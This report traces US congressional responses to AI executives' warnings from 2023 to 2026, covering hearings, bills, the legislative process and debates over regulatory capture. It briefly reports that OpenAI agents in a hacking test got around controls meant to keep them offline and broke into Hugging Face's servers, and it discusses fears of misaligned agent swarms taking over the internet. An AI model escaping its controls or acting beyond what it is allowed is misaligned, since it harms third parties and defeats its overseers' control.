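# How US lawmakers answered AI executives' risk warnings, and why no federal law followed

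## What the executives asked for and how Congress makes law

Since 2023 the heads of the leading American artificial intelligence (AI) companies have told Congress that their technology could cause grave harm, and have asked for federal rules. Lawmakers answered with hearings, outlines of possible laws and bills. By 6 December 2026 Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Bills usually define such models by the computing power used to train them.

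The warnings came in two waves. In 2023, about six months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, executives testified by invitation before a Senate subcommittee, mostly about what later models might do. In September 2026, they issued warnings in essays and social media posts, two months after AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into another company's computers.

### The 2023 hearings

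Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified on 16 May 2023 before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired it, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. *Oversight of AI* (dig.watch, 2023) contains Altman's written testimony and a transcript, which differ slightly in how firmly he put his proposals. In writing, he suggested that the government "consider" licensing or registration for models above a capability threshold, along with testing before release and publication of the results. He also wanted experts from many organisations to keep the safety standards up to date, and some form of international oversight.

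Altman went further under questioning. Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, asked whether such tools should need a licence and whether a new agency should oversee them. Altman replied that OpenAI had been calling for licensing and would be enthusiastic about an agency, and agreed that the agency should be able to take a licence away. Axios' *AI leaders*, a news report on the hearing, summarised the requests as a licensing agency, testing of potentially dangerous models before deployment, and independent audits, in which a body other than the company or the government assesses the company's models or safety practices.

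Industry executives disagreed even on that first day. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, sat beside Altman and told Graham that the country did not need a new agency. IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI, such as decisions on credit or employment, with existing regulators enforcing them.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, testified before the same subcommittee on 25 July 2023. His most specific warning was that within two or three years, AI systems might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. He asked Congress to secure the supply chain for advanced chips and models, set up a testing and auditing regime for new and more powerful models, and fund research into how to measure what such models can do.

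Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI, endorsed Blumenthal and Hawley's framework for a licensing law on 12 September 2023, four days after they published it. He also asked for "safety brakes" on AI that controls critical infrastructure such as the electricity grid, so that people could slow the AI down or switch it off.

### The warnings of 2026

Amodei had expanded Anthropic's request before the second wave began. In the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalled that Anthropic had at first settled on transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results, because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take. Amodei argued that the risks had now arrived and required binding rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, the agency that certifies aircraft. Qualified third parties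 would test every model above a computing-power threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, automated AI research that could speed up the other dangers, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' or operators' intentions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. The government could block a model that presented unacceptable risks, but only on those four grounds and with protections against political favouritism.

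A concrete case of loss of control occurred a month later, in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI agents in an internal test of hacking ability got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and, while looking for ways to pass the test, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

On 28 July, Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed a joint statement. The number later reached 1,171. In the statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the signatories asked the US government only to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask for a particular statute or an immediate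 slowdown. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Some signatories added blunter comments in a personal capacity. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, described a "deadly race" in which no company would stop alone, and wrote that survival depended on coordinating to slow it down.

Public alarm grew in the second week of September, when researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic researcher quits, says AI firms are ‘gambling with our lives’*). Coxon warned that some developers believed AI could threaten human life by the end of the decade, the Associated Press reported in ABC7 Los Angeles' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Researchers had resigned from AI companies with similar warnings before, but *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan,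 2026) noted that it was new for important staff still at Anthropic to endorse the warning in public.

OpenAI's clearest request to Congress came the same week, when its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, rather than Altman, called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation". The proposal included testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and a duty to report incidents, Reuters reported in *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (Business Standard, 2026). Reuters' list did not include licensing, which Altman had endorsed before the Senate in 2023.

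Two days later, on 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that drew in the other executives. Amodei argued for slowing the growth of AI capabilities because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because of the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

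The plan that followed had three steps, and each involved governments to a different degree:

- Anthropic would give outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like that of employees. It committed to this at once, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
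- The United States and other democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone could verify compliance.

Altman and Elon Musk, the head of xAI, backed Amodei within hours, though they committed to less than the headlines suggested. In a post quoted in full in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026), Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, but he made no request to Congress or the White House. Musk replied to Amodei's post on X to say that he agreed. Three days later the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), described all three men as seeking greater government oversight. That description fits Amodei's essay well, but for OpenAI it rests more on Lehane's statement than on Altman's post, and for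 Musk it rests on his brief reply.

In November, Amodei returned to the subject with a proposal meant for legislators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements of a possible law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole.

In 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the company's oversight bodies rather than to lawmakers. They argued that staff who see risks first must be free to work with outside experts, and feared that their dismissal would scare former colleagues out of doing so.

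### How a bill becomes law

A hearing like Altman's does not make law. Members of Congress call witnesses to gather information and draw attention to a subject, and they do not have to act on what they hear. Afterwards they may publish a framework, which outlines the principles of a possible law without legal text, or circulate a discussion draft, which offers proposed legal text for comment, but neither has formal standing in Congress.

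The formal process starts when a senator or representative introduces a bill. The chamber then refers it to the committee responsible for its subject. In the Senate, an AI bill may go to the Commerce Committee, which deals with technology and interstate business, or to the Judiciary Committee, which deals with courts and legal liability. The committee's chair largely decides which bills the committee discusses, and most are never discussed. If a bill is taken up, the members propose amendments and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber.

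A bill needs only a simple majority to pass the Senate, but under a practice called the filibuster, most bills need the support of 60 of the 100 senators to reach a final vote. The 2024 elections gave Republicans 53 seats, so a bill with only Republican support would fall seven votes short. A senator can try to bypass this process by asking for unanimous consent to pass a bill without a recorded vote, but a single objection blocks the request.

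The House of Representatives has no filibuster, but its leaders control which bills reach the floor. Both chambers must approve the same text before it goes to the president, who can sign it or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Sponsors sometimes skip part of this process by attaching their proposal to a larger bill that Congress has to pass anyway, such as the annual defence bill.

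Bills also face a deadline, because each Congress lasts two years and unfinished bills lapse when it ends. Everything senators introduced in 2023 and 2024 lapsed in January 2025, the month Republicans took control of the Senate from Democrats. Bills from 2025 and 2026 will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless they become law before then.

A president can act faster than Congress by issuing an executive order, but the next president can rescind it just as quickly. Joe Biden issued an order on AI oversight in 2023 and asked lawmakers to develop their own policies. Donald Trump rescinded the order soon after returning to office, according to ABC News.

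### Licensing, regulatory capture and preemption

Licensing means that a company must get the government's permission before it develops or releases certain models. At the 2023 hearing, Graham gave the example of nuclear power, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must license a reactor before anyone can build it. Registration, which Altman's written testimony offered as an alternative, is weaker, since a company would typically only have to tell the government what it is doing. Amodei's proposal of June 2026 comes close to licensing, but a developer that had completed the required tests could release its model without waiting for approval, unless an official blocked it.

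Critics of licensing often invoke regulatory capture, in which rules, or the agency that enforces them, come to serve the regulated companies instead of the public. If an agency required every new frontier model to pass a testing programme that cost $50 million, established companies could pay, but a start-up might not be able to. The rule would then protect the established companies from competition whether or not it made anyone safer. Axios reported as early as May 2023 that some in the industry feared effective rules would lock in the market's leaders at the time, including Google and the alliance of OpenAI and Microsoft.

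Capture can also work through rules that are too weak. In September 2026, experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be trying to set the terms of their own safety protocols, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Neither form of capture requires executives to lie about the danger, since a person can sincerely fear a technology and still prefer rules that suit their own company. This makes the accusation hard to prove or rebut. Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic had faced it for advocating regulation.

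Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. If Congress passed a law giving the federal government sole authority to regulate frontier models, California could no longer enforce those requirements, even if the federal law put little or nothing in their place. Congress can instead set a minimum standard and let states keep stricter rules. Whether to override stricter state rules is a separate question from how strict the federal rules should be, and lawmakers may agree on one but not the other.

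### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Altman testifies in the Senate and supports a licensing agency |
| 25 July 2023 | Amodei testifies and asks for testing and auditing of new models |
| 8 September 2023 | Blumenthal and Hawley publish their licensing framework |
| 12 September 2023 | Smith testifies and endorses the framework |
| 2024 | A bipartisan Senate working group recommends spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards |
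| 1 July 2025 | The Senate votes 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill |
| 29 September 2025 | Hawley and Blumenthal introduce the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, on federal testing of advanced models; Dick Durbin and Hawley introduce the AI LEAD Act, on liability for harm |
| June 2026 | Amodei proposes mandatory testing and a government power to block models |
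| July 2026 | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face; employees of frontier companies publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
| 9 September 2026 | News of Coxon's resignation from Anthropic spreads; Hawley writes to Altman demanding documents on the break-in |
| 10 September 2026 | Reuters reports OpenAI's call for mandatory national safety requirements |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei calls for a slower pace of development; Altman and Musk agree |
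| November 2026 | Amodei outlines five principles for frontier AI legislation |
| 6 December 2026 | No federal law on the safety of frontier models is in place |

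## Lawmakers who welcomed the warnings

Senators of both parties were almost grateful for the first warnings, in May 2023. Many had spent years questioning social media executives about harm that had already happened. Altman warned of possible harm and asked for a regulator, and several senators saw this as a second chance for Congress.

### The welcome of May 2023

Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who then chaired the full Judiciary Committee, called the hearing historic. He said he could not recall large companies coming before senators to "plead with us to regulate them", according to dig.watch's transcript. He added that many senators had built their careers on the belief that the economy thrives when government gets out of the way. Durbin asked IBM's Montgomery why the industry's thinking had changed. Montgomery replied that IBM's had not, and said the company depended on public trust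 in the technology and had called for targeted rules for years.

Blumenthal opened the hearing with a recording in which software imitated his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. He argued that Congress had faced the same choice with social media and failed to act, which allowed predators and toxic content to reach children. This time, he said, it had an obligation to act before the risks became real. Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, expected the consequences of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) to exceed those of social media by orders of magnitude, and said Congress must not be as late again.

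The committee had recent reasons to think this way. A week earlier it had unanimously approved four bills on the abuse of children online, a problem that Durbin said had gone almost two decades without attention. Graham described a mother who complained three times to a social media company that her child was being bullied through an app. The company never responded, the child killed herself, and the mother could not sue. Graham blamed Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from most liability for content supplied by others. Congress had wanted to help a young industry grow, and Durbin did not want to repeat the mistake.

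Graham favoured a licensing agency because it could move faster than Congress and the risk of going out of business would give companies a reason to be careful. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, had also concluded that Congress could not keep up with technology. He planned to reintroduce a bill to create a digital commission, which he compared to the bodies Congress had set up to police railroads and Wall Street.

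These lawmakers had reservations about some of the proposed responses. Blumenthal thought a new agency might be necessary, but warned that companies would "run circles" around it if it lacked money and scientific expertise. He also opposed a pause in development because he thought foreign adversaries would carry on. Cory Booker, a Democrat from New Jersey, dismissed a pause as unrealistic, describing AI development as a race.

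John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses which rules they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". Altman repeated his requests for licensing, testing and audits. Kennedy then asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer those rules. "I love my current job," Altman replied, and he offered to recommend other people. The exchange was often cited to show how warmly the Senate treated Altman, but Kennedy was an uncertain ally. He had begun by asking the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI and might damage it by regulating too eagerly. When Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and the third witness, proposed a safety review before any widespread release, Kennedy was not sure he agreed.

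VentureBeat reported that senators did not grill Altman as they had grilled Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook's parent company, Meta, in the late 2010s. Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* quoted a Washington Post reporter who found the session "much less combative" than the first appearances of Zuckerberg and the heads of Amazon, Twitter and Google's parent company. Altman had also courted lawmakers before the hearing, dining with around 60 of them the night before, according to Axios (2023).

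The committee was still tough on technology companies in general. *If child safety policies ‘were working, we wouldn’t be here today’* (Robison and Confino, 2024) described how it put the chief executives of Meta, TikTok, X, Snap and Discord "through the wringer" over child safety in January 2024. Blumenthal, who had praised Altman for caring deeply, asked Zuckerberg whether he believed he had a constitutional right to lie to Congress, according to *Blumenthal to Meta CEO* (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal).

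Asking for rules seems to be only part of the reason Altman received kinder treatment. When he returned to the Senate in May 2025, he stressed chips, energy and the need for American AI to prevail over an authoritarian version. Fortune (2025) reported that lawmakers were still deferential. Altman may have benefited both times from leading a company that senators associated with national success, and whose products did not yet have social media's long record of harm.

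### The argument from admission

No senator set out the full case for trusting the warnings, but Durbin's surprise and Blumenthal's regret fit together into an argument with three steps:

1. A company that calls its own technology dangerous speaks against its interest, because it may alarm customers and invite costly rules.
2. People rarely make damaging statements about themselves unless they believe them, so the admission is strong evidence of danger.
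3. Congress waited for proof of harm from social media and acted too late, so it should act on this evidence before the harm occurs.

American courts use similar reasoning. Judges normally exclude second-hand statements as hearsay, but they will sometimes admit one if it was so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. The argument also suits a subject that senators understood much less well than the witnesses did. If the people who understand a technology best, and profit most from it, are worried, an outsider has reason to worry too. Marcus had told the senators that the big technology companies' preferred plan amounted to "trust us" and had asked why anyone should. Yet after sitting beside Altman for the whole hearing, he said Altman's fears were plainly genuine.

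How strongly a warning shows that a company is worried depends on how often unworried companies would issue the same one. Suppose that 80% of companies that thought their technology dangerous would say so, and that 10% of unworried companies would too. A warning should then raise a senator's odds that the company means it eightfold. If 60% of unworried companies would issue the warning, because it earns goodwill or makes their product sound powerful, the odds should rise by only a third. These figures are invented, but they show how much the argument depends on its first step, from what a company says to what it believes. Even a sincere warning is direct evidence only of an executive's belief, which may be wrong.

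A general call for rules probably commits a company to very little. Altman's request was less novel than Durbin thought. Zuckerberg had also called for regulation at his tense first hearing in 2018, as MediaWell pointed out, and Quartz called such requests a "smart maneuver" that many technology executives had already made. Coons gave an example from the same hearing room: industry had been asking for a law on data privacy, and Congress had still not passed one. When Congress doesn't act, a company can ask for regulation for years without having to comply with any.

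Altman also told the senators that the benefits of the tools OpenAI had released vastly outweighed the risks, so his warning was not an admission that the company was selling a dangerous product. When Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii, doubted that anyone could design a licensing scheme for so broad a technology, Altman answered that he wanted licences for much more powerful future systems, not existing ones. This kind of warning does little to put off current customers, and it suggests to investors that the next product may be extraordinary.

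Blumenthal knew from experience that a company gives up little by supporting regulation until it commits to a specific rule. In his closing remarks, he described industries that say they favour rules, "but not those rules", and then dislike every rule anyone proposes. He sensed that these witnesses were different.

The hearing gave him mixed evidence. Altman accepted some rules that could have hurt OpenAI, including revocable licences, and wanted the regulatory pressure to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders rather than on start-ups. When Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked which models a law should cover, Altman suggested those able to manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents.

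Altman committed to less when asked other questions. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, asked him to commit to not training models on musicians' work without their consent. He agreed that creators should control how others use their work and benefit from it, but he did not commit. On lawsuits, he welcomed clearer laws in general terms, but Axios saw "no way" he would agree to total legal liability. The companies' conduct on actual bills is a better test than these answers.

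The first step therefore holds for the costly commitments but is weak for the general warnings that impressed Durbin most. This objection applies less to Blumenthal's lesson from social media, which does not depend on who gives the warning. If people with less to gain gave Congress evidence of danger, it would have a reason to act early whatever the executives' motives.

### Impatience in 2026

On the day of Altman's testimony, Fortune (2023) reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping rules. Three years later it still had not, and lawmakers who believed the warnings were frustrated with Congress itself. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," said Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and former technology executive, in an Associated Press report that ABC News carried on 15 September 2026. Blumenthal had wanted Congress to act before the danger was real, but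 Warner was describing a Congress that needed a shock first. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, doubted that even a shock would be enough, since Congress had not managed to pass a budget and he saw no reason to expect it to deal with AI.

Ossoff's change of tone was the most striking. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, he told a rally in Athens, Georgia, that a capable president would "rush inspectors into frontier labs" and lead the world towards an AI treaty. He said a capable Congress would set every committee to work and "those CEOs would be under oath next week" (Bluestein, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026, *Jon Ossoff calls for inspectors at AI research labs amid industry fears*). Altman had already testified under oath in 2023, and Ossoff was one of his questioners. That year Ossoff had asked for help drafting a law, but now he wanted an investigation. He was also running for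 re-election in one of the country's most closely watched races, and he aimed much of the speech at President Trump and the Republican speaker of the House.

Campaigning does not fully explain Ossoff's position, since he had supported tougher rules before. In July he had opened an inquiry with the White House's science office after researchers and the chief executives of several AI companies signed an open letter on biological risks, according to the Office of Senator Jon Ossoff's *Sen. Ossoff Raising Concerns About Bioterrorism & Biosafety Associated with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The signatories wanted the government to require screening of orders for artificially made DNA and similar molecules, to prevent anyone from using AI to help build a dangerous virus. Ossoff therefore acted partly on executives' word. However, the duty to screen orders would fall mainly on the companies that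 make the DNA, so the letter is weak evidence of whether AI executives would accept burdens on their own companies.

By September most of these lawmakers were relying on other evidence. Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, invited all senators to a private briefing on 16 September. His letter cited Coxon's resignation post and described the "extraordinary dangers" of AI, Curi (2026), in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, reported. The announced speakers were:

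- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field often called the "Godfather of AI"
- Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who had argued for greater caution for years
- Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in

Stan (2026) pointed out in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that the programme included nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta.

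This evidence was stronger than the testimony of 2023. Coxon gave up a job to issue a warning, which is the kind of sacrifice that the argument from admission requires. The break-in showed that AI agents could cause harm against their developer's wishes, whatever OpenAI's motives were, and Cotra could describe it as someone who didn't work for the company. The panel's weakness was that Hinton and Tegmark were both well-known advocates of caution, and none of the three speakers was there to argue that the danger was smaller than it looked.

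Sanders had also gone well beyond what the executives requested. On 3 September, before Coxon's resignation became news, he proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) and renewed his call for a pause on advanced development. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) linked the proposal to the companies' own admission that they might not be able to control their models. The same kind of admission had led Graham to propose a licence in 2023, so lawmakers who accept that the danger is real can still differ over how much to restrict the technology.

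Other lawmakers concluded that Congress should stop depending on the companies at all. "We cannot rely on them to regulate themselves," wrote Raphael Warnock, a Democratic senator from Georgia, in a post of 14 September (Warnock, 2026). Senator Mark Warner addressed colleagues who feared that rules would help China. He said in an interview that the United States could strengthen AI safety without losing the race to China (PBS News, *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety*, 2026).

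The welcome had also become more partisan. In 2023 Blumenthal described the effort as "deeply and broadly bipartisan", and Graham was among the keenest supporters of an agency. In September 2026 House Democrats met privately to discuss a response, while Republican leaders mostly urged caution or deferred to the White House. Some efforts were still bipartisan. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal had pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill. In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) expected senators from both parties to introduce another bill within days.

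Some of the impatience soon led to bills. On 23 September, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Warner planned to ask the Senate the next day to pass a bill requiring companies to run safety tests before releasing new models (Belmore, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*, 2026). A Republican objection blocked it, and Warner promised to keep trying (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 1 October 2026).

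## Lawmakers who suspected the companies' motives

Other lawmakers heard the same warnings and asked who would profit from the rules. They usually called their worry "regulatory capture", a term they used for two claims. One was that the leading AI companies wanted strict rules because smaller rivals could not afford to follow them. The other was that any agency Congress created to police the companies would end up serving them.

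Either claim can be true without the other. An expensive rule can drive out start-ups even if an honest agency enforces it, and companies can gain influence over an agency even if they sincerely wanted a strong regulator. The two problems also need different remedies. Congress can protect start-ups by exempting them, but an exemption would not reduce the largest companies' influence over the agency.

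### Rules that rivals cannot afford

JD Vance, then a Republican senator from Ohio, raised the worry about rivals on 11 July 2024, at a Commerce Committee hearing on data privacy and AI. He accepted that some dangers were real, such as chatbots that help predators reach children. But he said that chief executives who already had an advantage in AI often came to Congress to describe terrible dangers and urge quick regulation. He feared that if Congress acted "under duress from the current incumbents", it would benefit them rather than consumers, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's transcript, *The Need to Protect Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant* (2025).

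Vance put his question to Morgan Reed, president of ACT | The App Association, a trade group for app developers. Reed agreed, and said it was normal for companies with large compliance resources to make sure they were ready to comply. He described how a small business could use AI to check whether it was buying inventory at the right time. Such a business uses AI but does not compete with OpenAI to build frontier models, so his example shows little about whether rules for those models would shut out rivals.

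Two other Republicans at the hearing were blunter. Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, said that governments had often overstated risks to protect large companies that gave money to politicians. Eric Schmitt of Missouri argued that only the largest companies could comply with sweeping regulations, "which is precisely why I believe big tech supports these proposals". His only evidence for that motive was the effect he expected the regulations to have. Both men were attacking the Biden administration's general approach to AI, and Cruz was also attacking a privacy bill, but neither was discussing a licence for frontier models.

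Vance kept making the argument after he moved from the Senate to the vice presidency. In a speech at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, he told other governments that when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, they should ask whether the rule would benefit the public or the incumbent.

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in a post on X of spreading fear as part of a strategy of regulatory capture. He also blamed the company for a rush of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had written about his own fear of the technology.

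Amodei replied in a statement a week later. He wrote that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense, and that California's SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. The first argument applies only to start-ups that build products on Anthropic's models. Others train their own models and compete with Anthropic, which could want more customers and fewer competitors. The exemption is the better argument because it protects both kinds of start-up.

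### The economics of a compliance cost

The worry about rivals goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because a government can do things for them that they cannot do themselves, such as keeping out new competitors. A protective rule may be worth millions to each established company while costing each customer only a few dollars, so the companies have much more reason than their customers to organise and lobby, and politicians respond to the pressure. Wei, Ezell and colleagues note in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* that most commentators on AI have this kind of regulatory capture in mind.

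In a hypothetical case, a testing rule costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion and 40% for one earning $50 million. The larger company could easily afford it, but the smaller one might have to find new investors, sell itself or stop developing models. If the smaller company left the market, and the larger one kept more than $20 million a year in profit that it would otherwise have lost to competition, the rule would leave the larger company better off.

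Economists call this raising rivals' costs. R Street, a free-market think tank, applies the idea to AI and combines it with the story of the Baptists and the bootleggers. Both groups gained from bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists because they thought drinking was wrong and the bootleggers because the bans closed their legal competitors. On this view, sincere safety campaigners can make a rule respectable while industry lobbyists shape its details in their own favor.

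The result changes if the $20 million rule applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million. The smaller company would then pay nothing and gain an advantage over the larger one. Relative to revenue, the cost would be highest for a company just above the threshold, at about 4%. The same tests can therefore protect incumbents or handicap them, depending on which companies the law covers.

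Revenue can also be misleading, because a start-up with rich investors may spend far more than it earns. An economist told Wei and colleagues that the argument about barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" when a single training run costs billions of dollars. A $20 million test would add only 2% to the cost of even a $1 billion run.

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, correct faults or switch the model off. Open-weight developers let anyone download and run their models, and however much money they have, they cannot do these things for copies already downloaded. A duty to withdraw a dangerous model could therefore amount to a ban on releasing it openly. Exempting open models would avoid this, but the exemption would also cover powerful ones. Altman said he did not want to slow open-source work, but added that even a smaller model could cause great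 harm.

Companies also lobby for exemptions. Two of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who joined the French start-up Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the European Union's AI Act that would exempt it. Stigler's model focuses on powerful incumbents, so it does not predict that a challenger like Mistral would try to shape the law.

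Thresholds also go out of date. Altman told Ossoff in 2023 that a threshold based on computing power would be the easiest to set, but that it would have to change, for instance downwards as developers found more efficient algorithms. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved each year (another invented figure), then after three years a model as capable as those now at the threshold would need only an eighth as much and would escape the rule. Cheaper chips could have the opposite effect and push small companies over a threshold that Congress had meant for large ones. Altman preferred thresholds based on what a model can do, although he thought they would be harder to define.

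Someone has to keep either kind of threshold up to date. Congress is slow, so the obvious candidate is an agency with technical staff, but some lawmakers did not trust an agency to do it.

### An agency that ends up serving the companies

Hawley was suspicious of the companies' motives. Near the end of the May 2023 hearing, he said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and that this had been the country's history for 100 years. He gave no examples, according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), and he allowed that an AI agency might be different. He wanted people harmed by AI to be able to sue the companies, so his suspicion favoured tougher treatment of them, whereas Vance's favoured fewer rules.

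Blumenthal was nearly as pessimistic about agencies' record. He said one could think of five failures for every success in government regulation, and he included the agencies that oversee medicines and financial markets. But he did not rule out a new agency.

Marcus made both claims about regulatory capture when Welch asked the witnesses what dangers a new agency would bring. He said Congress might appear to act while "nothing really happens", and the rules might still keep out small companies because only the big ones could bear the burden. This could happen if, say, an agency demanded long safety reports that only companies with large legal departments could produce, and then did little with them. Marcus still favoured an agency, but he wanted independent scientists to work with governments and examine AI systems before their release.

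*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI regulation is especially vulnerable to this kind of capture because the technology changes quickly, the companies know more than their regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Capture can happen without bribery, because officials who know they lack expertise turn to people who have it, many of whom work for the dominant companies. Altman's offer to recommend people who could administer the rules was a small example of how this might start.

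In the Senate Commerce Committee statement *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, Cruz described a more deliberate plan, in which companies warn of existential danger, place former employees in the government to write frameworks and bills, and then applaud when lawmakers create a new bureaucracy. Wei and colleagues' interviews partly support his account. The experts they interviewed described companies that paid for technical staff in government, but talked more about people who had left Congress to lobby for AI companies. They also disagreed about how much this mattered.

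Groups other than AI companies might also capture an AI agency. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AI threatens the economic interests of schools, healthcare providers, lawyers, media companies and many other established groups. If they gained influence over a central regulator, they could use it against AI companies by holding back AI that competed with them. Congress has not created a federal frontier AI agency, so nobody can test these predictions on one.

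### Concentrated power

Democrats also worried about the companies' power. Booker told the May 2023 hearing that the "massive corporate concentration" he had seen on the internet was one of his biggest concerns about AI. The newer companies did not reassure him, because Microsoft was backing OpenAI and Google was backing Anthropic.

When Booker asked whether concentration was dangerous, Altman said that it had benefits as well as dangers. With only a few companies at the leading edge, he argued, the authorities would have fewer to watch. The answer was convenient for Altman, who ran one of those companies, but it was also a reasonable point about supervision. He expected the number to stay small because training frontier models took so many resources. If he was right, the market would be concentrated even without regulation, and a testing rule would be a minor obstacle to new competitors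 compared with the cost of computing.

Near the end, Booker returned to the subject and asked Altman whether a few rich and powerful companies might influence Washington. He complained that the government already picked winners. A Twinkie cost less than an apple, he said, because the government favored it. Booker concluded that only "rules of the road" would make the companies respect safety and democratic values, though Vance might have taken the same complaint as a reason to regulate less. Booker had also praised Altman's values, so he was not accusing him of bad faith.

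Welch did not accuse the witnesses of bad faith either. He drew a comparison with the railroads, which he said had been "running rampant over the interest of farmers", and treated regulation as a defence against private power. But he accepted that regulation could become too cumbersome, so he asked the witnesses about its dangers. Blumenthal worried that rules could "enable the big guys to get bigger", and said Congress also needed to look at competition law.

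The two parties therefore agreed more about the companies' motives than about what to do. Vance and Schmitt feared that regulation would give the largest companies more power. Booker and Welch thought the companies would have that power even without regulation, and wanted rules to limit it.

### What researchers have found

Wei and colleagues studied what capture of American AI policy might look like. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with experts, including current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that developed general-purpose AI. They asked what regulation should achieve, what the companies wanted and how they tried to get it, and sorted the answers by theme.

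Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none at all, the opposite of Vance's fear. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One of them thought that AI companies were not yet trying to use regulation to keep out competitors, because they had not yet turned their products into successful businesses. That reason has weakened since early 2024 as the companies' sales have grown. Most of the experts did not believe that the industry had already captured American policy.

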